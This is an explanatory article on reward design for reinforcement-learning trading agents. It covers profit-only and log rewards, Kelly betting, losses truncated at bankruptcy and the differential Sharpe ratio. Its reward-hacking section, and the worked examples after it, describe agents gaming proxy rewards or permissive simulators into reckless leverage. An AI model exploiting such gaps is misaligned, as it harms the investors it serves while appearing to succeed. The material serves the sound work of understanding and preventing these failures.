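# Reward design for trading agents: profit-only rewards, penalties for losses and reckless policies

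## How a trading agent learns from a reward, and what the investor wants

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest score. In finance, the program is a trading agent. It observes prices and its own account, buys or sells, and after each step receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes, and training changes that rule to increase the total reward. Researchers have tried this on markets since the mid-1990s, but most of the work is recent. *The Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Finance* (Pippas, Ludvig and Turkay, 2024) reviewed 167 publications, of which only 27.5 per cent date from before 2016.

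The obvious choice of reward for a trading agent is the money it makes. But the investor usually wants other things too, such as not going bankrupt, and training cannot account for a wish that doesn't affect the reward. Reward design is the problem of choosing a reward formula that reflects these wishes.

### One turn of the loop

Halperin, Kolm and Ritter (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the parts of the learning problem. The state is the information available to the agent at a given moment: prices, volumes, its positions and its cash. The action is a trade or the decision not to trade. The environment is the market, which is usually simulated during training.

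*Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (Saidd, 2026) describes a currency-trading simulator that works in hourly steps. The agent observes the closing price of one hour and picks an action. The simulator fills the order at the opening price of the next hour, deducts the costs, and values the account at that hour's close. It then computes the reward from the result, and the next turn begins. The gap between observing a price and trading is deliberate, because a simulator that lets future information leak into the decision will show profits that no real trader could have made.

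Many simulators replay old prices. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026), the environment moves through historical data and acts as both broker and exchange, with no transaction costs. Replay normally assumes that the agent's trades do not affect future prices, an assumption that *CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026) states openly. This is reasonable for a small account, but an agent trained this way can't learn how its own orders would affect a real market.

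### What goes into the account

A position is the amount of an asset that the agent holds. A long position gains when the price rises. To take a short position, the agent borrows the asset, sells it, and must buy it back later. A short position gains when the price falls, but its potential loss is unlimited because the price can rise without limit. Transaction costs include the broker's commission, the spread between buying and selling prices, and slippage, the difference between the price the trader expected and the price they got.

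Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 dollars and buys 50 shares at 100 dollars each, with a trading cost of 0.2 per cent, or 10 dollars. It now has 4,990 dollars in cash. The price rises to 106, then drops to 97, and the agent sells all 50 shares, paying another 9.70 dollars in trading costs.

| Event | Account value | Change in value | Profit realised so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000.00 | – | 0 |
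| Buys at 100, price goes to 106 | 10,290.00 | +290.00 | 0 |
| Price drops to 97 | 9,840.00 | −450.00 | 0 |
| Sells at 97 | 9,830.30 | −9.70 | −169.70 |

The second column shows the account marked to market, with open positions valued at current prices, so gains and losses count immediately. The last column shows realised profit, which counts a trade only when the agent closes it (here with both trading costs charged at the sale). The two totals match once the agent has sold, but they give it quite different signals before then. If the episode had stopped before the sale, a reward based on realised profit would never have included the loss.

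The usual profit-only reward is the change in account value, as in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automated Stock Trading* (2025):

$$R_t = V_{t+1} - V_t$$

where $V_t$ is the account value at step $t$. Add these rewards up and everything in the middle cancels, leaving the final value minus the starting value. The path drops out. In the example the account fell by 450 dollars from its highest point, a drawdown of about 4.4 per cent, and an agent that had lost the same 169.70 dollars without ever being ahead would have collected the same total.

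Leverage is the size of a trader's positions relative to their own capital. Saidd's simulator caps it at 30. At that level, a trader with $10,000 can hold a $300,000 position, and an adverse move of 3.3 per cent wipes out the account. Brokers protect themselves by requiring a deposit against losses, called margin, and by closing positions when the account gets too low, and the simulator does the same.

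One more measure comes up constantly. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns:

$$\text{Sharpe ratio} = \frac{\bar{R} - R_f}{\sigma}$$

A strategy that beats the risk-free rate by 1 per cent a month on average, with a standard deviation of 2 per cent, has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.5. If another strategy beats the risk-free rate by 1.5 per cent a month with a standard deviation of 6 per cent, it earns more but has a lower ratio, 0.25.

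### How training changes the policy

An episode is one run of the loop from a fresh account to an end point, such as the close of the trading day or the end of the price data. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making* describes how Nand and Guney (2026) trained a simulated market maker, a trader that continuously quotes prices at which it will buy and sell. They ran 400 episodes of at most 200 steps, and ended an episode early if the agent's cash fell to zero or its inventory went below zero.

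Ending the episode at bankruptcy works as a kind of penalty, because the agent loses whatever reward it would have earned in the remaining steps. The penalty is large for an agent that expects to earn a lot, but an early end raises the total reward of an agent that expects to keep losing money.

The reward formula also affects how much a loss counts against a gain. *AlphaZeroBeta* (2026) includes a toy environment whose reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the new account value and the old one, with a tiny minimum account value to keep the logarithm finite. Starting from an account of 1, a doubling gives a reward of about 0.69 and a total loss gives about −27.6, so offsetting one total loss takes about forty doublings. If the reward were simply the change in account value, one doubling would offset it.

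Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones.

Q-learning is one of the standard ways to do it, and Felizardo, Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Applied to Trading Systems*, trace its use on portfolios. The program keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and corrects the estimate after every step:

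$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, the share of the error that the program corrects at once. Suppose the estimate for buying is 20 and the estimate for staying out is 25. The agent tries buying anyway, because it has to experiment sometimes to learn. It earns a reward of 90 and lands in a state whose best estimate is 50. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the new evidence is worth 90 + 0.9 × 50 = 135, which is 115 above the old estimate, so the estimate for buying rises by 0.1 × 115 = 11.5 to 31.5. Buying now has a higher estimate than staying out, so the policy has changed. Other methods adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely when high total reward follows them. In both cases, the reward is the agent's only measure of success.

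### What profit leaves out

Investors usually want to limit their losses. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average of total reward and ignores the spread around it. Halperin and colleagues say this is often inadequate for finance, especially when the reward is pure profit and loss. An average can hide tail risk, the risk of a rare loss far larger than the usual ones.

Investors also want to avoid losing everything. Consider a policy that doubles the account with probability 0.9 each month and loses all of it with probability 0.1. The expected account value grows by a factor of 1.8 a month, to about 357 times the starting sum after ten months. But the chance that any money is left by then is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. An agent whose reward is the change in account value would choose this policy over one that reliably gains 50 per cent a month, but most investors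 would not. The policy is reckless, meaning that it accepts a chance of ruin or large loss that the investor would refuse.

The investor needs profit on future prices, but the agent earns its reward on past prices. With limited history, it may learn chance patterns that won't recur. Saidd reports a cumulative return of 57.09 per cent and a Sharpe ratio of 0.765 for one configuration, both measured on the training data, and therefore makes no claim about performance on other data. Pippas and colleagues recommend backtests, stress tests and continuous monitoring before and after an agent goes live. The reward itself does not provide these checks on the finished policy.

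Finally, the investor wants the agent to stay within the law. Placing orders to mislead other traders is illegal in most large markets, but profit made that way adds to the account just like any other profit.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward in a way that does not serve, or that harms, the goal the reward stands for. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. Call the reward used in training the proxy, and the reward that would capture the real goal the true reward. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

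$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

In other words, moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Suppose one trading policy has an expected profit of 100 and a 1 per cent chance of ruin, and another has an expected profit of 120 and a 10 per cent chance of ruin. If the investor counts ruin as a further loss of 500, the true values are 95 and 70, so the investor prefers the first policy even though the second has the higher expected profit.

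Leaving something out of the reward doesn't always do harm. Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that can clean three rooms, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot is rewarded for only two of them, a choice of rooms that earns more reward is never worse for the owner. If it is rewarded only for the attic, cleaning the attic earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two. Roughly, omissions are safe as long as everything omitted matters less, combined, than any single thing included.

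That assurance no longer holds once policies may randomise freely. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all such policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action in that state. Small changes to a policy can shift those frequencies, and if two non-constant rewards rank any policies differently, some shift raises one sum and lowers the other. For a finite set of policies, a useful unhackable proxy does exist, subject to a small technical correction in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026).

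The theorem covers every proxy that ranks policies differently from the true goal, which surely includes profit if the investor cares about ruin. But it proves only that a bad trade-off exists somewhere among the possible policies. Only experiments can show whether training finds it, and Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. They also assume a finite number of states and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Drawdown fits that format only if the state includes the account's highest value so far.

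*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way closer to what a trading firm might use. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, which for a firm could be its existing strategy. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy that does worse on the true reward than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as less strict than the definition by Skalse and colleagues. Under the 2024 definition, an agent that takes somewhat too much risk would not count as hacking if it still beats the old strategy by the investor's own standard.

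The fault may lie in the environment rather than the reward. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a flawed reward, where the agent scores well within the rules but misses the point, from an environment with too few constraints, where the agent gets around the task through a bug or an omission. A reward for realised profit is flawed if it lets the agent hold losing trades open until the episode ends. A simulator that fills orders at prices no longer available is a flawed environment, and Saidd warns that simplified simulators can produce policies that are profitable "only because the simulator is permissive". The designer fixes the first problem by rewriting the reward and the second by rewriting the simulator.

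*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines the second kind of fault separately, as model exploitation. It occurs when two policies swap rank between the simulated market and the real one while the reward stays fixed. Model exploitation is harder to rule out than reward hacking because, even for a finite set of policies, a useful, unexploitable simulator is not guaranteed to exist in general. Dharna and colleagues acknowledge that the two faults overlap in practice. If a simulator leaves out transaction costs, the account values are wrong, and so is any reward computed from them.

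### Four views on the reward

Some designers reward profit alone, measured as the change in account value after costs or as the gain on closed trades. Others reward risk-adjusted return, using measures such as the differential Sharpe ratio, a version of the Sharpe ratio that a program can compute at every step. Others keep profit as the main term and subtract penalties for losses, drawdown, large positions or forbidden conduct. Still others set risk limits outside the reward, using constraints that block an order or close a position regardless of what the agent has learned.

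## The view that profit is the right reward

One argument for rewarding profit alone is that profit is easier to measure than risk. Profit is what the investor receives, and an account statement shows it to the cent. Two analysts can calculate different volatilities for the same account if they choose different time windows.

A trading system can forecast prices accurately and still lose money. Pippas and colleagues describe an older approach in which a model learns to minimise forecasting error and a separate rule turns its forecasts into trades. If the model correctly predicts a rise of 0.1 per cent, but buying and selling costs 0.2 per cent, anyone who trades on the forecast loses money. Hanetho (2023), in *Deep Policy Gradient Methods in Commodity Markets*, argues that an agent should maximise returns instead, because returns are closer to the trader's ultimate goal, and that the reward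 must include transaction costs.

Hanetho's agent trades natural gas futures. It chooses a position $a$ between −1 and 1, which is the fraction of its capital that it holds in gas, with negative numbers for short positions. When the price changes by a proportion $y$, that fraction drifts to

$$a' = \frac{a(1+y)}{1+ay}$$

If an agent has half its capital in gas and the price of gas rises 10 per cent, gas becomes 52.4 per cent of its capital. To get back to half, the agent has to sell gas worth 2.4 per cent of its capital, and the cost of the sale comes off the reward. An agent that trades too often therefore earns less, so the designer doesn't have to decide how often it should trade.

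Adding other terms to profit does require such decisions. To set a penalty for volatility, the designer must know how much profit the investor would give up to make the account one point less volatile, and few investors could say. The agent may also exploit the new term. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 5 dollars for every sale at a gain, so that the agent will take its gains regularly. The agent holds a position that has gained 100 dollars, and each sale costs 1 dollar. Selling everything at once gives a profit of 99 dollars and a reward of 104, while selling in twenty pieces gives a profit of only 80 dollars but a reward of 180.

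The theorem by Skalse and colleagues supports this argument. If the investor cares only about expected profit, profit is the true reward, and any non-constant reward that ranks policies differently is hackable.

Supporters of profit-only rewards can account for risk in the environment rather than in the reward. The simulator can charge interest on borrowed money, fill large orders at worse prices, close positions when the margin runs out, and end the episode at bankruptcy. A bankrupt agent earns nothing more, so an agent that maximises profit has a reason to protect its account, though this reason is sometimes too weak. These rules also don't prevent misconduct such as price manipulation.

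### When staking everything maximises profit

Consider a bet that pays even money and wins with probability 0.55. An agent starts with 1,000 dollars, repeats the bet many times, and chooses what fraction $f$ of its account to stake. Each bet multiplies the expected account by

$$0.55(1+f) + 0.45(1-f) = 1 + 0.1f$$

This is largest when $f = 1$, so an agent that maximises expected money stakes everything every time. After ten bets, its expected balance is $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.59, times the starting sum. But a single loss empties the account, and the chance of winning all ten bets is $0.55^{10}$, about 0.25 per cent. An agent that wins them all has 1,024,000 dollars, and the entire expected value comes from that outcome.

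The prospect of losing future bets doesn't deter the agent. Because the agent can stake each dollar in its account, that dollar is worth 1.10 dollars in expectation with one bet left and 1.21 with two. Future bets raise the value of a dollar lost and a dollar won by the same factor, so betting every dollar remains attractive.

This changes if future profit doesn't grow with the account. Suppose the market is so small that the agent can never stake more than 100 dollars. Each full-size bet then has an expected profit of 10 dollars, however rich the agent is. An agent with a thousand bets ahead of it would lose about 10,000 dollars of expected profit by going bankrupt, so the environment gives it a reason to bet carefully while its account is small, as supporters of profit-only rewards hope.

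An agent may also fail to discover the policy that its reward favours. If it learns only from each episode's total, and it tries staking everything in 400 episodes of ten bets each, there is a 36 per cent chance that all 400 episodes end in ruin, in which case it would rate staking everything as a very bad policy.

### Rewarding growth

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, analysed this kind of bet. He imagined a gambler who receives tips about results over an unreliable wire and can still bet at the original odds. Kelly noted that staking everything maximises the gambler's expected capital, but called this "little comfort", since after many bets the gambler would probably be broke. He proposed maximising the long-run growth rate of the capital instead. For an even-money bet that wins with probability $q$, the growth rate is

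$$G(f) = q\log(1+f) + (1-q)\log(1-f)$$

Growth is highest when $f = 2q - 1$. When $q$ is 0.55, the best stake is 10 per cent of the account, and growth is about 0.5 per cent per bet. The table shows what happens to 1,000 dollars over 100 bets. Half of all agents end at or above the median.

| Stake | Average log growth per bet | Expected account | Median account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0038 | 1,647 | 1,455 |
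| 10% | 0.0050 | 2,705 | 1,650 |
| 20% | −0.0001 | 7,245 | 986 |
| 50% | −0.0889 | 131,501 | 0.14 |
| 100% | −∞ | 13.8 million | 0 |

The expected account balance keeps rising with the stake. The median balance peaks at a stake of 10 per cent, and at 20 per cent it is slightly below the starting sum.

To turn growth into a reward, the designer replaces the change in account value with the change in its logarithm:

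$$R_t = \log V_{t+1} - \log V_t = \log\frac{V_{t+1}}{V_t}$$

These rewards add up to the logarithm of the final account minus the logarithm of the starting account. This is still a profit reward, because it has no term for volatility or drawdown and ranks any two certain outcomes in the same order as profit does. It can rank uncertain outcomes differently. Halving the account subtracts as much reward as doubling it adds, and losing everything makes the total negative infinity, so no finite gain can make up for any chance of total loss.

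In practice the loss is finite, because programmers set a minimum account value. With the minimum in *AlphaZeroBeta*, an agent would accept a double-or-nothing bet on its whole account if the chance of losing were below about 2.4 per cent. The designer has to choose this minimum, which effectively sets the penalty for ruin.

The logarithm also does not protect the agent against wrong probabilities. Suppose the bet won 60 per cent of the time in the agent's training data, but its true chance of winning is 55 per cent. The agent will stake 20 per cent of its capital, the best stake for a 60 per cent chance, and its growth will be about zero.

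Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, describes an investment that the investor Mohnish Pabrai estimated had an 80 per cent chance of at least doubling, a 19 per cent chance of breaking even and a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. Kelly's formula gives a stake of 97.5 per cent of one's wealth, but Pabrai put in 10 per cent. Ziemba thinks the smaller stake was sensible, partly because Pabrai could have miscalculated the probabilities and partly because he had other opportunities.

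### Samuelson's objection

Economists describe a person's taste for risk with a utility function, which assigns a value to each level of wealth. The growth-maximising stake maximises the geometric mean of wealth, which is the same as maximising expected log wealth, so it is the best choice for someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth. Some writers recommended it to everyone who invests for long enough. Samuelson (1971) argued in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* that this was a mistake.

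Ziemba retells an example from Samuelson's letters. A stock either quadruples or falls to a quarter of its value, with equal probability, and cash earns nothing. Three investors split their money between the stock and cash. Tom's utility is the square root of his wealth, Dick's is the logarithm, and Harriet's is minus one divided by her wealth, which makes her the most cautious. Tom puts everything in the stock, Dick half, and Harriet two ninths. An investor who cares only about expected money would put everything in the stock and borrow to buy more.

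Suppose Dick persuades Harriet to copy him. By her own standard, one round at two ninths is as good as a guaranteed gain of 11 per cent, while one round at a half is no better than keeping cash. Ten rounds at two ninths are as good to her as a guaranteed 2.87 times her money, while ten at a half are still no better than cash. Yet Dick will very probably end up richer than Harriet if they play long enough. Samuelson accepted this but argued, in Ross's (1999) summary, that a probability approaching one is too weak a reason to call every other choice irrational. Harriet cares about how badly things go when Dick loses.

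Kelly used the logarithm for a different reason, which he wrote had nothing to do with how the gambler values money. Logarithms of successive gains add up, so the law of large numbers applies to them, and a gambler who stakes the growth-maximising fraction will eventually get ahead of anyone who keeps to a different fraction and stay ahead. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* similarly treats log utility as the growth rate that one account experiences over time. It also warns that people can justify reckless behaviour by abusing the freedom to choose any utility function. But Kelly conceded that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with being rich. Investors do stop at some point, so Samuelson's objection seems logically right to me, and it is consistent with Kelly's concession.

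A simulation by Ziemba and Donald Hausch shows how much the difference matters in practice. An investor starts with 1,000 dollars and makes 700 bets, each with an expected gain of 14 per cent of the stake. In 1,000 repetitions, full Kelly stakes produced a median final account of 17,269 dollars, and 166 accounts grew more than a hundredfold. But 130 failed to finish above 1,000 dollars, and the worst ended with 18. Half-size stakes produced a lower median, 8,043 dollars, but only 46 accounts failed to finish ahead, and the worst ended with 145. An investor who would choose the smaller stakes would find an agent with a log reward too aggressive, even though it never risks everything on one bet.

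The designer can allow for this by using a different utility function $u$:

$$R_t = u(V_{t+1}) - u(V_t)$$

These rewards add up to $u(V_T) - u(V_0)$ for any $u$. With Harriet's function, the agent will take less risk than with the logarithm. So the objection doesn't rule out rewards that depend only on the account's value. But it weakens the claim that such rewards don't depend on the designer's guesses, because someone has to choose $u$, and choosing plain profit means choosing a utility function with no risk aversion.

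### Why some texts call log returns blind to risk

Some work on reinforcement learning treats log rewards as risk-neutral too. Filos (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management*, writes that summed log returns reward only profit, and expects agents trained on them to be highly volatile. Hanetho says that log return after costs assumes a risk-neutral trader, and adds a separate term for risk. The apparent disagreement with Kelly comes mostly from differences in how freely the agent can choose its stake.

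If an agent holds a fraction $a$ of its account in an asset, and the price changes by a proportion $y$, the logarithm of its account changes by $\log(1+ay)$. When price changes are small, the average of this is roughly

$$a\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}a^2\sigma^2$$

where $\mu$ is the asset's average return per step and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. The second part works like a penalty for risk, and it grows with the square of the position. The best position is $\mu/\sigma^2$. For an asset with an average daily return of 0.05 per cent and a standard deviation of 1 per cent, that is five times the account. If the rules forbid leverage, the agent takes the largest position allowed, which is its whole account. An agent rewarded for plain profit would do the same. In this setting, the logarithm has no effect on the choice, and it is fair to call the reward blind to risk. With leverage of 30, the agent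 with the log reward would stop at five, while the agent with the plain profit reward would go to 30.

Hanetho's formula also puts the position outside the logarithm, so the reward before costs is $a\log(1+y)$. This makes the reward proportional to the position, so if the asset's average log return is positive, the best position is always the maximum. If Samuelson's stock had a 55 per cent chance of quadrupling, the agent would maximise Hanetho's reward by investing everything, but would maximise the logarithm of its account by investing 58 per cent. The formula also understates ruin on short positions. If an agent goes short with its whole account and the price doubles, it loses everything, but its reward is only −0.69, the same as for a fully invested long position when the price halves.

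Many trading agents have even less freedom. Pippas and colleagues describe a profit reward in which the designer fixes the size of the position, and the agent chooses only whether to be long, short or out of the market. This is like another case in Kelly's paper, in which a gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. Kelly says this gambler should maximise expected money. If he makes the bet with a 55 per cent chance of winning 1,000 times, his expected profit is 100 dollars, and his chance of ending with a loss is less than one in a thousand.

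People seem to adjust their choices in a similar way. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* describes an experiment in which participants chose roughly as if they had log utility when gains compounded and linear utility when gains added up. Plain profit is therefore a reasonable reward for a trading agent if someone else sets a small, fixed position size. It becomes dangerous when the agent can reinvest its profits and choose how much to stake.

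### Losses that disappear at zero

So far the agent has only staked money it owns. With leverage it can lose more than its account holds, and the result then depends on how the simulator handles bankruptcy.

Suppose an agent has 100 dollars and uses ten times leverage to hold a position of 1,000 dollars. The price is about to move by 20 per cent, and the chance that it moves in the agent's favour is 0.45. The agent will either gain 200 dollars or lose 200 dollars, so its expected profit is

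$$0.45 \times 200 - 0.55 \times 200 = -20$$

Now suppose the simulator ends the episode when the account reaches zero and ignores the other 100 dollars of the loss. The expected profit becomes

$$0.45 \times 200 - 0.55 \times 100 = +35$$

A losing bet has become a winning one, and more leverage makes it look even better:

| Leverage | Expected profit, all losses counted | Expected profit, losses stop at zero |
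|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 5 | −10 | −10 |
| 10 | −20 | +35 |
| 30 | −60 | +215 |

The two columns agree up to five times leverage because the account can cover the whole loss. Above about 6.1 times, the bet has a positive expected profit if the account value cannot fall below zero. An agent trained in this simulator would learn to avoid the bet at low leverage and take it at high leverage. The profit formula is correct, but the simulator gives it the wrong account value.

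A log reward avoids this mistake, since the reward for an account of zero is negative infinity. But a similar mistake can occur if the episode ends earlier. If the simulator stops when the account has lost half its value, and records the loss as exactly half, the bet at ten times leverage has an expected log reward of $0.45\log 3 + 0.55\log 0.5$, which is about +0.11, so the agent would take it.

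The simplest fix is to let the account go below zero and count the debt in the reward. With plain profit, the expected value is then −20 again. A log reward needs a separate rule for debts, because negative numbers have no logarithm. The designer also has to model how a broker closes positions. If the price falls gradually, the broker may be able to sell before the account reaches zero, which limits the loss. If the price jumps overnight, the sale may leave a debt. If the broker agrees to absorb such debts, the investor really does have an expected profit of 35 dollars, with a 55 per cent chance of losing the whole account. Whether the bet is reckless then depends on whether the investor would accept that chance.

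### The comparison with fund managers

Shareholders of a limited company face similar incentives, because they can lose what they invested but don't have to repay the company's debts. If a company has 100 dollars of its own and borrows 900 to make the bet above, its shareholders expect to gain 35 dollars and its lenders expect to lose 55 (ignoring interest). Real lenders protect themselves by charging interest, demanding collateral or refusing the loan. A simulator that cancels the debt for free does none of this. If it charged the agent 55 dollars for the protection, the agent's expected profit would return to −20 dollars.

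Fund managers often receive a share of the profits without paying a share of the losses. Suppose a manager who receives 20 per cent of any profit makes a trade that will gain 20 million dollars with probability 0.45 or lose 20 million with probability 0.55. The investors expect to lose 2 million before fees, but the manager expects a fee of 1.8 million. Doubling the trade doubles both figures. The fee works like a call option, a contract that gains value when a price rises above a set level and costs its holder nothing further when the price falls.

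This kind of pay doesn't always lead to ruin. Ziemba reports that the Medallion hedge fund charged a 5 per cent management fee plus 44 per cent of net new profits, and had very few losing months between January 1993 and April 2005. A manager with a good strategy has years of future fees to protect, and may also have savings in the fund and a reputation to lose. But Medallion is perhaps the most successful hedge fund in history, so its record is little evidence of how managers with weaker strategies would behave, since they have less to lose by gambling.

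If the designer starts each episode with a fresh account, an agent that goes bankrupt loses only the chance to trade for the rest of that episode. Near the end of the episode it has little left to lose, so an agent whose account cannot fall below zero has the most to gain from a large bet then.

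## The view that the reward should measure risk-adjusted return

Most investors would prefer a fund that earned 12 per cent with hardly a bad month to one that earned the same after losing a third of its value along the way. Moody and Saffell (1998), in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, argued that a designer should train a trading system directly on the measure the investor will use to judge it, whether that is profit, utility or risk-adjusted return. Saffell (2005), in *Knowledge Discovery for Time Series*, added that most modern fund managers try to maximise risk-adjusted return, and that the Sharpe ratio is the most common measure of it.

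The Sharpe ratio can differ between agents that receive the same profit reward. Suppose two agents trade positions of a fixed size for a year. One alternates between monthly returns of 0 and 2 per cent, and the other between gains of 11 per cent and losses of 9 per cent. Both average 1 per cent a month, so they make the same profit. But the standard deviations are 1 and 10 per cent, which gives monthly Sharpe ratios of 1.0 and 0.1 if the risk-free rate is zero. A utility function of final wealth would also give both agents the same score, because their accounts end with the same balance.

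### A Sharpe ratio for every step

A single return has no standard deviation, so it has no Sharpe ratio. The designer could wait until the end of the episode and reward the agent with the Sharpe ratio of all its returns. But an agent that made 1,000 trades would then receive one number for all of them, and would need very many episodes to learn which trades had helped.

John Moody and Lizhong Wu's solution was the differential Sharpe ratio, which estimates how much each new return changes the ratio. The program keeps a moving average $A$ of returns and a moving average $B$ of squared returns, and updates both after each return $R_t$:

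$$A_t = A_{t-1} + \eta(R_t - A_{t-1}), \qquad B_t = B_{t-1} + \eta(R_t^2 - B_{t-1})$$

The number $\eta$ sets how quickly old returns fade. At 0.01, the averages reflect roughly the last 100 steps. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so the Sharpe ratio at any moment is

$$S = \frac{A}{\sqrt{B - A^2}}$$

To find the effect of a new return, treat $S$ as a function of $\eta$ and differentiate it at $\eta = 0$. The numerator changes at the rate $R_t - A$. The variance changes at the rate $(R_t^2 - B) - 2A(R_t - A)$. Putting these into the quotient rule and collecting terms gives

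$$D_t = \frac{B(R_t - A) - \tfrac{1}{2}A(R_t^2 - B)}{(B - A^2)^{3/2}}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the averages before the new return. The first term in the numerator is positive when the return is above average. The second term lowers the reward when the squared return is above its own average, which is how risk enters.

Suppose an agent's returns have averaged 1 per cent with a standard deviation of 2 per cent. Then $B = 0.02^2 + 0.01^2 = 0.0005$ and the Sharpe ratio is 0.5. If the next return is 5 per cent, the reward is

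$$D = \frac{0.0005 \times 0.04 - 0.005 \times 0.002}{0.000008} = 1.25$$

With $\eta = 0.01$, this predicts that the ratio will rise by 0.0125, and an exact calculation gives almost the same answer. Over many steps, the rewards multiplied by $\eta$ add up approximately to the total change in the ratio, much as changes in account value add up to profit.

Saffell's agents use recurrent reinforcement learning. The policy's inputs are recent price changes and its own last position, which matters because changing position costs money. After each step, the program calculates how a slightly different position would have changed $D$ and adjusts the policy to increase it. Saffell tested this on very noisy artificial prices with short trends, using trading costs of 0.2, 0.5 and 1 per cent. All 100 experiments produced a positive Sharpe ratio on the test data, and the agents traded less when costs were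 higher. Because he had designed the prices to be predictable, these results are weak evidence of how the agents would perform in real markets.

Saffell also used recurrent reinforcement learning to switch between the S&P 500 index of American shares and Treasury bills. Over a test period from 1970 to 1994, a committee of 30 trained systems made a total profit of 5,860 per cent after costs, compared with 1,348 per cent for holding the index. The committee's Sharpe ratio was 0.83, compared with 0.34 for the index. A comparison with the index can't separate the effect of the reward from the effects of the inputs, the learning method or the committee's voting.

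### Large gains, losing records and leverage

The differential Sharpe ratio has a peak. Differentiating $D$ with respect to the new return shows that the reward is highest at

$$R^* = \frac{B}{A}$$

if the average return is positive. In the example, that is 0.0005 / 0.01, or 5 per cent. A gain of 10 per cent gets a reward of −0.31, the same as a return of zero. Large gains raise the average, but they raise the standard deviation by more. Saffell pointed out this flaw himself and called it counter-intuitive.

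How often this flaw matters depends on the agent's Sharpe ratio per step, $S$, because the peak is $1/S$ standard deviations above the average return. For a monthly trader with a monthly ratio of 0.5, the peak is two standard deviations above average, and about one month in 44 would exceed it if returns followed a normal distribution. For a daily trader with an annual ratio of 1, it is about 16 standard deviations above average, and returns that high almost never occur. So the flaw mostly affects agents that are doing very well or that receive rewards at long intervals.

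The problem is more serious when the agent has been losing money. Suppose the average return is −1 per cent and the standard deviation is still 2 per cent. Staying out of the market now earns a reward of +0.31. Betting 10 per cent of the account on a fair coin toss earns an average reward of +6.56, and even losing the toss earns +0.31. The reward favours risk because, when the average return is negative, a larger standard deviation brings the ratio closer to zero.

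*Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) found the same incentive for fund managers. If a manager's average return partway through an evaluation period is below the risk-free rate, the way to maximize the Sharpe ratio for the whole period is to use extreme leverage for the rest of it. An investor who has just lost money would probably want the opposite. The incentive doesn't necessarily prevent an agent from learning, though. In one of Saffell's simulations, the agent performed poorly for the first 2,000 steps and well afterwards.

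The Sharpe ratio also does not change with leverage, so it cannot show how much leverage is too much. An asset with an average daily return of 0.05 per cent above the risk-free rate and a standard deviation of 1 per cent has a daily ratio of 0.05. With leverage of 30, the average excess return rises to 1.5 per cent and the standard deviation to 30 per cent. The ratio is still 0.05, but the account is much more likely to be ruined. Saffell's single-asset agents avoid this problem because they trade positions of constant size. A designer who lets the agent choose its leverage needs some other way to limit it.

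### Counting only the losses

To stop penalising large gains, Saffell replaced the standard deviation with the downside deviation, which includes only negative returns:

$$DD = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min(R_t, 0)^2}$$

The downside deviation ratio is the average return divided by $DD$. He wanted to address drawdown more directly but found it cumbersome to minimise, and he cited earlier work in which the downside deviation ratio closely tracked a ratio based on maximum drawdown.

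The per-step version comes from the same method as before, with a moving average of squared losses in place of $B$:

$$D_t = \frac{DD^2\left(R_t - \tfrac{1}{2}A\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}A\min(R_t, 0)^2}{DD^3}$$

When the return is positive, the last term in the numerator is zero and the reward rises linearly with the return. The table compares the two rewards for an agent with an average return of 1 per cent, a standard deviation of 2 per cent and a downside deviation of 1 per cent. The columns have different scales, so their values are comparable only within a column.

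| New return | Differential Sharpe ratio | Differential downside deviation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| −5% | −5.00 | −18.0 |
| 0% | −0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 1.25 | 4.5 |
| 10% | −0.31 | 9.5 |
| 15% | −5.00 | 14.5 |

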